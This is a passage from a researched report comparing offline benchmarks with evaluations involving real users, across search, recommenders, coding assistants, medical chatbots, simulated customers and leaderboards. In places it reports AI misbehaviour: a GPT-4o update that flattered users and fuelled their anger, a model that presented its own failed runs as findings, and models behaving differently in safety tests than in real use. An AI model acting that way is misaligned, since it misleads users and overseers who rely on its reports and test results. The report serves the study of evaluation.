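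There were two plausible reasons. The better formula might have worked on the benchmark's queries but not on the ones people typed (a difference in inputs), or it might have improved people's search results without helping them (a difference in outcomes). In *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results*, Turpin and Hersh (2001) examined the rankings produced by the searchers' own queries. The better engine ranked relevant documents higher for these people too, with gains similar to those in the offline test. Turpin and Hersh concluded that searchers using the weaker engine most likely made up for it by finding and using relevant documents further down the list.

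This resembles the behaviour of Wolt's customers, who apparently scrolled to their usual restaurant when the ranker moved it down. Such behaviour may be less common outside a trial, because people who have agreed to spend a session searching have more reason to read on than people with a passing question. The trial had 24 searchers, so it could also have missed a modest benefit.

Lecture slides by Scholer (2012) list further studies, from 2005 and 2006, in which an offline test favoured one engine but users did equally well with both. The slides collect examples of conflict, so they do not show how often offline tests and trials agree.

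### Recommending video games

Jannach and Lerche (2017), in *Offline Performance vs. Subjective Quality Experience*, asked people what they thought of recommendations instead of measuring success at a task. Their offline data came from Steam, an online video game shop, and covered 5,184 active players and 1,845 games. They hid a fifth of each player's games and counted how many of the hidden games each recommender put in its top ten.

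The trial then tested four of the recommenders. GBPR learns from the games that groups of players own in common. The hybrid combines GBPR's scores with the similarity between games' descriptive tags. BPR++ also learns from ownership and tags, but has a correction that makes it recommend fewer popular games. SimilarGames imitates Steam's lists of games similar to those a player owns.

Each participant saw six games from each recommender, rated each list, and ranked the four lists by how much they liked them. Of the 158 participants, 104 finished and 97 had collections close enough to the Steam data to be usable. A list earned four points for each first place and one for each last place. The final column shows the published totals divided by 97, so a recommender ranked at random would average 2.5.

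| Recommender | Share of top ten that the player owned, offline | Average number of owners of a recommended game | Points per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBPR | 20.6% | 974 | 2.46 |
| Hybrid | 18.9% | 735 | 2.60 |
| BPR++ | 16.6% | 697 | 2.31 |
| SimilarGames | 9.2% | 346 | 2.63 |

The offline results matched the participants' judgments of which recommender was better in only two of the six pairs. SimilarGames had a statistically significant lead over BPR++, which had scored almost twice as high offline, but did not differ significantly from the other two recommenders. When participants rated how well each list matched their preferences, all four recommenders averaged between 3.5 and 4 out of 7, with no significant differences.

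As on the Swiss news site, the offline test probably favoured recommenders that suggest popular items, which players are likely to own already. Participants found GBPR's lists the least novel. One person whose collection was mostly single-player games was recommended only online multiplayer games.

The trial probably understated the differences between the recommenders. GBPR, the hybrid and BPR++ would have needed retraining for every new participant, so Jannach and Lerche showed each participant these recommenders' lists for the most similar player in their data. In offline tests, this shortcut lowered accuracy but left the order of the recommenders unchanged. The participants, mostly in their twenties and keen players, also judged lists without buying anything. Jannach and Lerche describe an earlier field test on mobile games in which one type of recommender attracted many clicks but no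 extra sales, so a favourable opinion might not lead to a purchase either.

### Programming with better and worse models

Programming trials can measure something closer to what an employer wants, such as how quickly people finish working code. Hussein Mozannar and colleagues describe a website they built for such trials in *The RealHumanEval* (2024). In their study, 243 people solved programming tasks with help from language models, either through completions in the editor or through a chat window. The models came from the CodeLlama-7b, CodeLlama-34b, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o families. The researchers chose them so that benchmark scores rose from one family to the next but were about the same within each family.

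People were more productive with models that had higher benchmark scores, so the benchmarks were a useful guide to which model family would help more. But productivity did not rise in proportion to the scores. For both completions and chat, a large gap between two models on the benchmark could correspond to a small gap in productivity.

One likely reason is that writing code is only part of the job. Suppose a programmer takes ten minutes over a task and spends six of them reading the problem, checking the code and fixing errors. A model that wrote perfect code instantly would save the other four minutes and perhaps some of the checking. A benchmark score rises with every extra problem the model solves, even one the programmer would have solved quickly.

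The participants' preferences were a poor guide to their performance. This makes acceptance rates and the votes in Copilot Arena harder to interpret, since both record which suggestions people like. The trial is limited because its tasks were short and set by the researchers, and because dividing 243 people among several models and two kinds of help left few for each comparison. It is better evidence of the broad trend than of the difference between two closely ranked models.

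### Medical advice to the public

In programming, the better model at least helped more. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, found a much larger gap between a model's own score and that of its users. Their randomised trial gave 1,298 people written scenarios describing a patient's symptoms and asked them to name the likely conditions and choose a course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked, such as a search engine.

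The researchers also gave the ten scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either measure. An exam score could not have shown this, because an exam has no control group and does not measure how well people do with the sources they already have.

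The models' knowledge was lost in the conversations when some participants left out important symptoms and others did not take up a relevant condition that the model had mentioned. The models were also sensitive to wording. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in similar terms, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these failures. The models did well on medical exam questions about the same subjects, but their scores did not predict how participants fared. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition about 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, so the simulation would have missed much of the problem.

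The trial's participants were reading about an imaginary patient, so they could not look at a rash again or notice that the pain had moved, as a real patient could. All three models date from 2024, and current ones may ask better questions. It would take another trial to show whether they do so well enough to help the public. An exam could show little improvement, because the 2024 models already had near-perfect scores for identifying the conditions.

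### Language models that play the customer

Simulated users are popular because conversations with people are slow and expensive to collect. A simulated user of an assistant is a language model, unlike simulated clicks in search, which come from a formula. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, one model plays the customer and receives written instructions, such as which flight to change and what the customer will accept. The model under test plays the agent, which can look up and change records and must follow the company's rules. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct final state. The test has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

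Two studies in 2026 kept the tasks but replaced the simulated customer with people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 Americans to play the customer, with three people for each of the 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models in that role, and the highest rate was 77.8%. The table shows how GPT-4o's behaviour as a customer differed from people's.

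| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| With a polite expression such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach or request | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers make the agent's job easier than real people do. In one task, a person returning an air purifier gave details only when the agent asked and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the customer, gave its name and postcode in a full sentence, confirmed the refund method unprompted and finished in three. Simulated customers also complained less when the agent made mistakes.

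Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty and averaged the gaps between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers. For the 16 simulators in their main results, the average gap ranged from about 10 to 22 percentage points. Two groups of people differed by about 8 points on the same measure, so the best simulators matched a group of people nearly as well as a second group did. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to discard conversations in which participants had played their role badly. Some of the discarded conversations probably showed the agent failing with confused customers, so the true gap may be larger than the study found.

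In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on 18 of the shop tasks with people recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. To choose the tasks, the researchers ran the whole set five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer, then took three tasks from each level of success, from zero to five successful runs.

| Tasks | Success with simulated customers | Success with people in the US |
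|---|---|---|
| Hardest level | 0% | 30.8% |
| Fourth level | 60% | 39.0% |
| Average of all six levels | 50% | 45.2% |

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation makes the hardest tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy. The first part is less certain than the second, because the simulated scores come from the same five runs that they used to sort the tasks. If an agent has a 20% chance of completing a task, it will fail all five runs about a third of the time, and the task will then appear in the hardest level with a success rate of zero. A second set of simulated runs would therefore have reproduced some of the 30.8%. This kind of chance can't easily explain the shortfall at the fourth level. GPT-4o averaged 67.8% over all the shop tasks, so new simulated runs of the fourth-level tasks would tend to score above 60%, further from the human result.

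The overall overstatement is only about five points because the errors at different levels partly cancel out. The overstatement also varied between groups of people. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly as the simulation implied, but only 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 or older, the rate was 33.4%, though that group had only 22 people. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

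The causes of failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of those with people, and the customer alone for 40% of the simulated failures and 62% of those with people. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would concentrate on mistakes in carrying out requests and might neglect misunderstandings with customers.

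### Making the simulation more realistic

Telling the simulator to behave more like a person has had mixed results. In a test on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But the share of messages containing a dash, a habit of language models, rose from 59% to 73%, against 1.7% for people, and the average gap in success rates widened from 18 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues had more success by telling the simulator to limit politeness, which reduced the error for the groups it had represented worst.

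Another approach is to train the simulator on real users' messages. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes work in which such simulators substantially lowered an assistant's apparent performance, and attributes the drop to the simulators' realism. But a lower score does not prove that a simulator is realistic. The four specialised simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested also made the agent less successful, but they often seem to have played the user badly. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

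In many tests, simulated users also rate the agent afterwards, and the error again favours the agent. Zhou and colleagues asked participants and GPT-5.1 to fill in the same survey. GPT-5.1's rating of how human the agent seemed was higher than the participants' by 55% of the scale, although it was slightly stricter than they were about whether the agent had completed the task.

The results of the program that checks the database also differed from participants' judgments. Participants considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those that it passed. The participants were not necessarily right, since a customer may be pleased with a refund that the shop's rules forbid.

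Simulators' ratings can be more reliable when they judge conversations that people have already had. SimulatorArena (2025) contains 909 conversations in which people worked with an assistant on mathematics or a document and then rated the assistant. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes simulators trained to predict such ratings. Their scores followed people's more closely than those of models that had only been given instructions. Rating a finished conversation is easier, as *PRISM-X* (2026) points out, because the simulator can see what a real person said.

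Neither τ-bench study can show whether simulated users rank agents correctly, since each tested only one agent with people. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the customer, GPT-4o's success rate as an agent on the full set of shop tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, so two teams using different simulators could report different results for the same agent. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested whether four existing methods of checking simulators would detect one that gave a chosen agent more favourable feedback. None did, even though the favouritism changed the agents' scores and ranks. A simulator built on the same model as one of the agents might favour that agent, much as an automatic relevance judge may favour rankers that use the same model.

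### Grading finished work

Some models now work alone for long periods, and people see only the result. Evaluators can have experts grade these models' output as they would a colleague's, without recruiting users. The research organisation Epoch AI does this with tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Staff check the output against the requirements that a human employee would have to meet. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

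In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% on average, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are almost level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor in analysing a data centre.

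In the previous round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, October 2026). On the index at that time, GPT-6 Astra shared first place and Fable 5.1 was behind it (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). In both rounds, the Claude model did better relative to its OpenAI rival on Epoch's tasks than on the index.

The kind of work involved may be part of the explanation. In October, models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks requiring judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 crowded too much information into the chart. Such faults have little chance to appear in benchmarks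 that a program can grade automatically.

A model that meets 65% of the requirements may have done less than 65% of the job, since the requirements it meets may be the easier ones and someone still has to find and correct the rest. The October round had 11 tasks, so one model's very poor results on a few of them could account for much of a gap like the one in November. The tasks also come from a single organisation, and another employer's work might favour a different model.

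Epoch's choice of tasks also keeps the average down. Before the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step. The scores therefore reflect the work that remains difficult. Using a model instead of human graders would save time, but its grades would probably be too generous, because in November the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

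## Errors in data from real users

Data from real users contains errors. People ignore correct suggestions and approve of bad answers, and logs leave out many of the requests that went wrong. A live test with too few users can also make the worse system look better by chance. Yet researchers who compare a benchmark with real use usually treat the user data as correct and attribute any disagreement to the benchmark.

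### Correct suggestions that programmers ignored

Izadi and colleagues hand-labelled a sample in which three models each answered 1,690 real requests for code. Of the roughly 5,000 suggestions, 605 (12%) exactly matched what the programmer went on to write, but the programmer had not accepted them. Because more than one model may have given the correct answer to the same request, these 605 suggestions came from between about 200 and 605 requests. Over the whole study, users accepted an average of only 4.91% of suggestions.

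The log does not record why people ignored these suggestions. Some may have picked the same text from another tool, because Code4Me competed with every other completion tool in the editor. In 163 of the 605 cases there was already code to the right of the cursor, which two of the models could not use as context, so accepting the suggestion might have interfered with that code. Others probably kept typing. Users accepted more suggestions in Java than in Python, although the suggestions were about equally accurate. Izadi and colleagues think this is because Java is wordier, so a suggestion saves more typing.

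Errors in the other direction were rarer. Programmers accepted 54 suggestions and then changed them, most often by replacing a variable name. Another 112 would have worked but differed from what the programmer wrote, so an exact-match test would count them as wrong.

An acceptance rate of 5% therefore doesn't mean that 95% of the suggestions were wrong. Acceptance rates are also a poor basis for comparing products. Microsoft reported 10% for IntelliCode Compose and GitHub reported 27% for Copilot, but the three tools offered different kinds of suggestions at different moments.

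### What the acceptance rate predicts

Of the usage measures GitHub compared, the acceptance rate still correlated most closely with how productive programmers felt. Ziegler and colleagues emailed a survey to 17,420 Copilot users in early 2022 and matched 2,047 responses to four weeks of usage data. Respondents rated their agreement with 12 statements, including one that they completed tasks faster with Copilot, and the researchers averaged the ratings into one score. The table shows how closely several measures correlated with that score, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one.

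| Measure | Correlation with perceived productivity |
|---|---|
| Share of shown suggestions that the user accepted | 0.24 |
| Share of shown suggestions accepted and mostly unchanged after ten minutes | 0.22 |
| Share of shown suggestions accepted and completely unchanged after ten minutes | 0.17 |
| Characters accepted per hour | 0.16 |
| Share of accepted suggestions completely unchanged after ten minutes | 0.00 |

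Whether code survives seems a more demanding test than whether someone accepts it. On average, 64% of each user's accepted suggestions were unchanged after 30 seconds and 46% after ten minutes. But among accepted suggestions, survival had no relation to how productive people felt. Ziegler and colleagues propose that a suggestion the programmer has to rework may be as useful as a perfect but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes. GitHub's later decision to count retained characters as well still makes sense, because it guards against favoring a model whose code people accept but soon delete.

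Even the best correlation, 0.24, is weak, because it means that the acceptance rate accounts for less than 6% of the variation in perceived productivity. The survey compared people with one another, so it can't show that a model with a higher acceptance rate would make the same person more productive. Perceived productivity can also differ from actual productivity. Ziegler and colleagues cite a small trial in which people liked Copilot but finished their tasks no faster than with IntelliCode.

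They also warn that a company could raise the acceptance rate without helping anyone, by cutting each suggestion in half and showing the second half only after the user accepts the first. Suppose users accept 25 of 100 suggestions. After the change, they see 100 first halves and accept 25, then see 25 second halves and accept them all. The acceptance rate rises from 25% to 40% (50 of 125), but users end up with the same code.

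### Requests and people missing from the logs

A replay usually leaves out cancelled requests, as Hellendoorn and colleagues had to, which probably makes its scores too high. The size of this error cannot be measured from their log, but a rough calculation gives its range.

The best model had an MRR of 43.5% on the completions that developers applied, which were 24% of the events. If it had also been tested on the 20% that they cancelled, and had failed on all of them, its MRR over both groups would be 43.5 × 24 / 44, or about 24%. If it had done half as well on the cancelled completions as on the applied ones, the figure would be about 34%. The lower figure is too pessimistic, because a cancelled request is not always a failure. In a study of six developers that Izadi and colleagues summarise, programmers often used the list of completions as a debugging tool.

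This selection also favours the system that produced the log, so Hellendoorn and colleagues left Visual Studio's own ranking out of their results. In a replay, a new tool would get no credit for cancelled requests that it could have answered.

Izadi and colleagues dropped about three in ten of the completions in their log because the model had returned nothing or the programmer had written nothing afterwards. As a result, their evaluation does not penalize a model for failing to answer, and it leaves out cases where the programmer may not have wanted a suggestion.

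The users in a log can also be unrepresentative. Only 168 of Code4Me's 1,203 users (14%) agreed to share the code around their requests, and the whole hand-labelled sample comes from them. Programmers with confidential code were probably less willing to share it, but it is unknown whether their requests were harder. About 12% of recipients of GitHub's Copilot survey gave usable responses, and these respondents had a slightly higher acceptance rate than Copilot users in general.

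### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, after a live test in which users seemed to like it. The company withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, or too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

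OpenAI had three kinds of evidence before the release:

- The offline tests generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- The A/B test gave the model to a small number of users. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use in such tests, and the results suggested that people liked the new model.
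- Expert testers, who talk to each new model at length, were less happy. Some said that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It trusted the users' response instead, and later called this the wrong decision.

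The update also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Thumbs ratings were therefore used both to train the model and to judge it. A model that learns to win ratings by agreeing with people will look good in a test that counts ratings. Cursor's acceptance rate is harder to interpret for a similar reason, because Cursor trains on user reactions.

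User data also helped to reveal the problem. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI has published no figures from the A/B test, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the update. The company has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results are good.

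### Rankings built from votes

Public leaderboards also depend on what people like. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has users vote between pairs of anonymous models and turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on two million of these contests and 243 models, and argue that the site's rules favoured a few large companies. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

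The main objection in "The Leaderboard Illusion" is to private testing. Arena let companies test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names and publish only the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Scores vary by chance, so the best of many scores will tend to overstate a model's quality.

To show that a company can gain by entering a model several times and publishing only the best score, Singh and colleagues entered the same model in Arena twice. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company can exploit this noise by choosing the higher score. If the published margins of about ±20 points are 95% confidence intervals, the typical error in each score is about 10 points. Publishing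 the better of two identical copies would then add about 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 would add about 20.

The two sides disagree widely about the size of this effect on the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. On Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of its contests. Arena's simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which corresponds to winning about 52%. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena argues that the researchers' result depends entirely on how much they assumed the versions' scores would vary, and that their simulation mixes lucky scores with real differences between versions.

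Arena is probably right that luck alone adds little to a score when each version gets thousands of votes. The gain also shrinks as new votes arrive after release, because the earlier luck doesn't affect them. If half of a model's votes came after its release, about half of the gain would be gone.

New votes don't remove real differences between versions, however, and Arena sees no need to remove them, because it considers helping companies find their best model part of a benchmark's purpose. But the version voters like best may not be the best at other things, or even the one the company releases. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* mentions that the company with 27 private versions then published a model that ranked second. Willison (2025) quotes a statement by Arena that the Llama 4 model on its leaderboard was a version customised for human preference, and that Meta should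 have made this clearer. Arena then added the publicly downloadable version.

Companies can also train models on the questions Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. They chose ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but Arena points out that the test uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as the judge, so the experiment doesn't measure a gain in human votes. The result makes it plausible that a company can train for votes without improving its model much in other ways, but doesn't show how far any company has done so.

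Arena's rules, as updated in April 2026, let all companies test several versions of a model privately. Arena labels a score preliminary until enough votes arrive after release. A company that offers early access on the site must confirm that it will release the same model. The rules still don't require companies to publish the scores of every version they test, which Singh and colleagues had called crucial.

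The votes also contain biases. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes an experiment in which the site turned 10% of ordinary chats into contests between two models. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. In May 2026 Arena added terms to its formula to remove both effects, much as search researchers correct clicks for position, but this kind of correction can deal only with biases that someone has noticed.

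In June 2026 Arena launched a ranking of AI agents based on users' votes and behaviour, including whether they download files, retry a request or express disapproval. One of its measures left out relevant cases, as a log without cancelled requests does. It checked whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so an agent that made no mistakes earned no credit. In September Arena changed the measure to count every turn it could judge.

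### When an A/B test picks the wrong system

Chance alone can make a live test misleading, even if it measures the right thing. In the simulation by Konishi and colleagues, the ordinary A/B comparison picked the worse recommender in 27% of trials, and the offline comparison did so in 9%.

The A/B test did measure each recommender more steadily than the offline method. To choose between two systems, however, an evaluator needs a precise estimate of the difference between them. If A and B are the estimated results of the two systems, the variance of the difference is

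Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive if the two estimates tend to be too high or too low together. It is zero in an A/B test, where different people use each system, but can be well above zero when both estimates come from one log. The invented variances below produce error rates like those in the simulation if B is truly better by 0.85 and the errors follow a normal distribution.

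| | Var(A) | Var(B) | Cov(A, B) | Var(A − B) | Chance of picking the worse system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/B test | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 27% |
| Both scored on A's log | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 9% |

The estimate for B is noisier in the second row, but most of the noise cancels out in the subtraction. In the simulation, the A/B test most often erred by overestimating the worse system and underestimating the better one in the same trial. This happened in 20.26% of trials, compared with 3.39% for the offline comparison. Interleaving and replaying two rankers on the same requests also benefit from shared data in this way.

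Shared data helps only if the two systems behave similarly. The next table shows the variance formulas of Konishi and colleagues applied to a single item, for a rare outcome such as a click and equal groups of visitors. Each figure, multiplied by the item's click rate and divided by the number of visitors per group, gives the item's approximate contribution to the variance of the difference. The last column is for the researchers' own method, which uses data from both groups.

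| How often the old and new systems show the item | Ordinary A/B test | Offline, old system's log only | Method of Konishi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 2% and 20% | 0.22 | 1.62 | 0.15 |

In the first row, the offline comparison adds a third as much noise as the A/B test. In the second, it adds seven times as much, because the few clicks in the old log get very large weights. Under these formulas, the offline comparison is less noisy than the A/B test for an item as long as the new system shows it less than three times as often as the old one. The researchers' method avoids the large weights by comparing each system with an imaginary one between them.

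The offline comparison also requires common support and known probabilities, as any off-policy estimate does, and the simulation met both conditions. The simulation's log came from the same simulated users as its live test, whereas a company's log is older than its test and may reflect different users or products.

The 27% error rate also depends on the size of the test. It counts every trial in which the worse system had the higher average, however small the lead. Companies usually wait for a statistically significant difference, so many of these trials would have ended without a decision. Adding users to an A/B test steadily reduces its chance error. A longer log also reduces chance error in the offline comparison, but it can't correct wrong probabilities or make up for items the old system never showed.

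## How to measure the gap for a particular benchmark

A team can check in steps how well a benchmark matches its own users' requests, starting with the one that takes the least work. Each step detects only some of the differences in inputs, labels and outcomes.

| Step, from cheapest to most expensive | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the mix of items and reweight the score | Inputs, where the kinds of request differ | Differences inside each kind, labels, outcomes |
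| Score the same models on real requests | Inputs, and labels if users supply the answers | Outcomes |
| Have users label a random sample of results | Labels | Outcomes |
| Replay stored conversations through the new model | Inputs, and failures nobody had thought to test | Users' reactions |
| Run the new model silently beside the old one | Inputs, and faults in the live system | Users' reactions |
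| Run an A/A test, then an A/B test | Outcomes | Whatever the live metric does not count |

### The mix of requests

The first step is to sort the benchmark's items and a random sample of real requests into the same categories, such as method calls and variables, and compare each category's share of the two sets. This requires no new model runs. A few hundred requests are usually enough. If 40% of 400 sampled requests belong to one category, the standard error of that share is about 2.4 percentage points.

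The team then recalculates the benchmark score as if the benchmark had the real mix:

reweighted score = Σ (share of real requests in category) × (benchmark score in category)

The invented figures below are for a code-completion model.

| Kind of request | Share of benchmark | Share of real requests | Benchmark score | Score on real requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method calls within the project | 10% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
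| Library calls | 30% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Local variables | 60% | 20% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Overall | | | 0.76 | 0.49 |

The reweighted score is 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.58. Reweighting removes 18 of the 27 points between the benchmark and real use. The other 9 points remain because real requests are harder than benchmark items of the same kind. A team that stopped here, without the last column, would wrongly expect a score of 0.58 in real use.

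In the programming logs that Hellendoorn and colleagues studied, a larger part of the drop remained, about two thirds for the dynamic n-gram model. Finer categories would help only if the team could work out what makes the real requests harder. Reweighting also can't help with a category that the benchmark lacks, such as questions with no answer in the documents, which made up a fifth of users' questions in Chroma's study.

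Reweighting also adds noise when the benchmark has few items of a kind that is common in real use. If the benchmark in the example has 200 items, the 20 that are method calls within the project carry 40% of the new weight. The standard error of the overall score rises from about 2.7 points to 5.1. Writing more items of that kind would reduce the error.

Requests can also differ in style, which a list of categories may not capture. Evaluators can check for this by asking a language model to tell test items from real requests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI with GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). The model classified 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of the items in each group of conventional tests. It relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce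 a file called `solution.py`.

This shows that the inputs differ, but not that the difference affects the score. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models working as agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, so these benchmarks understated performance. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test and telling it an incorrect one moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. Reweighting by topic would not remove a gap that depends on what the model thinks the test is for.

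### The order of the models

The next step is to run the same models on the benchmark and on a sample of logged requests. This measures the difference in scores and shows whether the two sets rank the models alike. If the logged requests have one set of answers from the benchmark's own rule and another from users' choices, the team can also tell how much of the gap comes from the inputs and how much from the labels. Comparing scores on the benchmark and the logged requests under the benchmark's rule shows the effect of the inputs, and comparing the two sets of answers to the logged requests shows the effect of the labels.

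The team can summarise the match with directional agreement, which is the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, or with Kendall's τ, which is that share minus the share of pairs in the opposite order. Suppose the benchmark ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and the logged requests rank them A, C, B, D, E. Nine of the ten pairs match, so directional agreement is 90% and τ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

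A τ of 0.8 is hard to judge without knowing how well two samples of real requests would agree. The team can estimate this by splitting its logged requests at random into two halves and ranking the models on each. If the halves also agree with a τ of only 0.8, the benchmark's shortfall from perfect agreement may be due to chance. Each half is noisier than the full set, so this comparison slightly favors the benchmark. The team should also check pairs of models with similar scores separately, since weak models raise τ here as they do in search evaluation.

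### How many past live tests are enough

Logged requests can't show whether a benchmark predicts what happens when users get the new model. For that, the team needs past live tests of models that it also scored offline. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate of agreement. If the offline score picked the live winner in a share *p* of *n* tests, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

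Amazon's best metrics agreed with the live result in 98 of 101 pairs, so *p* is 0.970 and z²/n is 0.038. The numerator is 0.989 ± 0.038, and dividing by 1.038 gives a range from 0.916 to 0.990.

| Correct predictions | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.44 to 1 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.60 to 0.98 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.72 to 1 |
| 19 of 20 | 0.76 to 0.99 |
| 98 of 101 | 0.916 to 0.990 |

Three correct predictions out of three are compatible with a benchmark that does no better than chance. For a perfect record over n tests, the lower limit of the 95% Wilson interval simplifies to n / (n + 3.84). It passes 0.5 after four tests, 0.8 after 16 and 0.9 after 35. Most teams will not have 35 suitable live tests, so a good record will usually support the benchmark without proving it.

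The formula assumes that the tests are independent. Comparing every pair among a few versions of one model, as in the RepoMasterEval study, gives more pairs than independent tests, so the interval will be too narrow.

Past live tests also can't show how often good models score poorly offline, because models with low offline scores seldom reach users. The only way to find out is to occasionally live-test a model that scored poorly offline. A team can limit the risk by choosing one that scored only slightly worse and showing it to few users.

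### Correcting an automatic judge with a few user labels

For open-ended answers, a benchmark often relies on an automatic judge, such as a language model that passes or fails each answer, and this judge may be stricter or more lenient than users. Reading a sample of the failures is a good way to start checking for this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a safety score of 0.868 on hateful content, against 0.943 for the previous model. OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate offensive text, which its rules allow.

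Prediction-powered inference estimates how users would have judged a large set of answers from a small number of user labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in the journal *Science* in 2023. In an invented example, a judge passes 82% of a model's answers to 10,000 real requests. The team asks users to label a random 200 of the same answers. On these 200 the judge passes 81% and users pass 73%, so the judge is too generous by 8 points. The estimate is

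82% + (73% − 81%) = 74%

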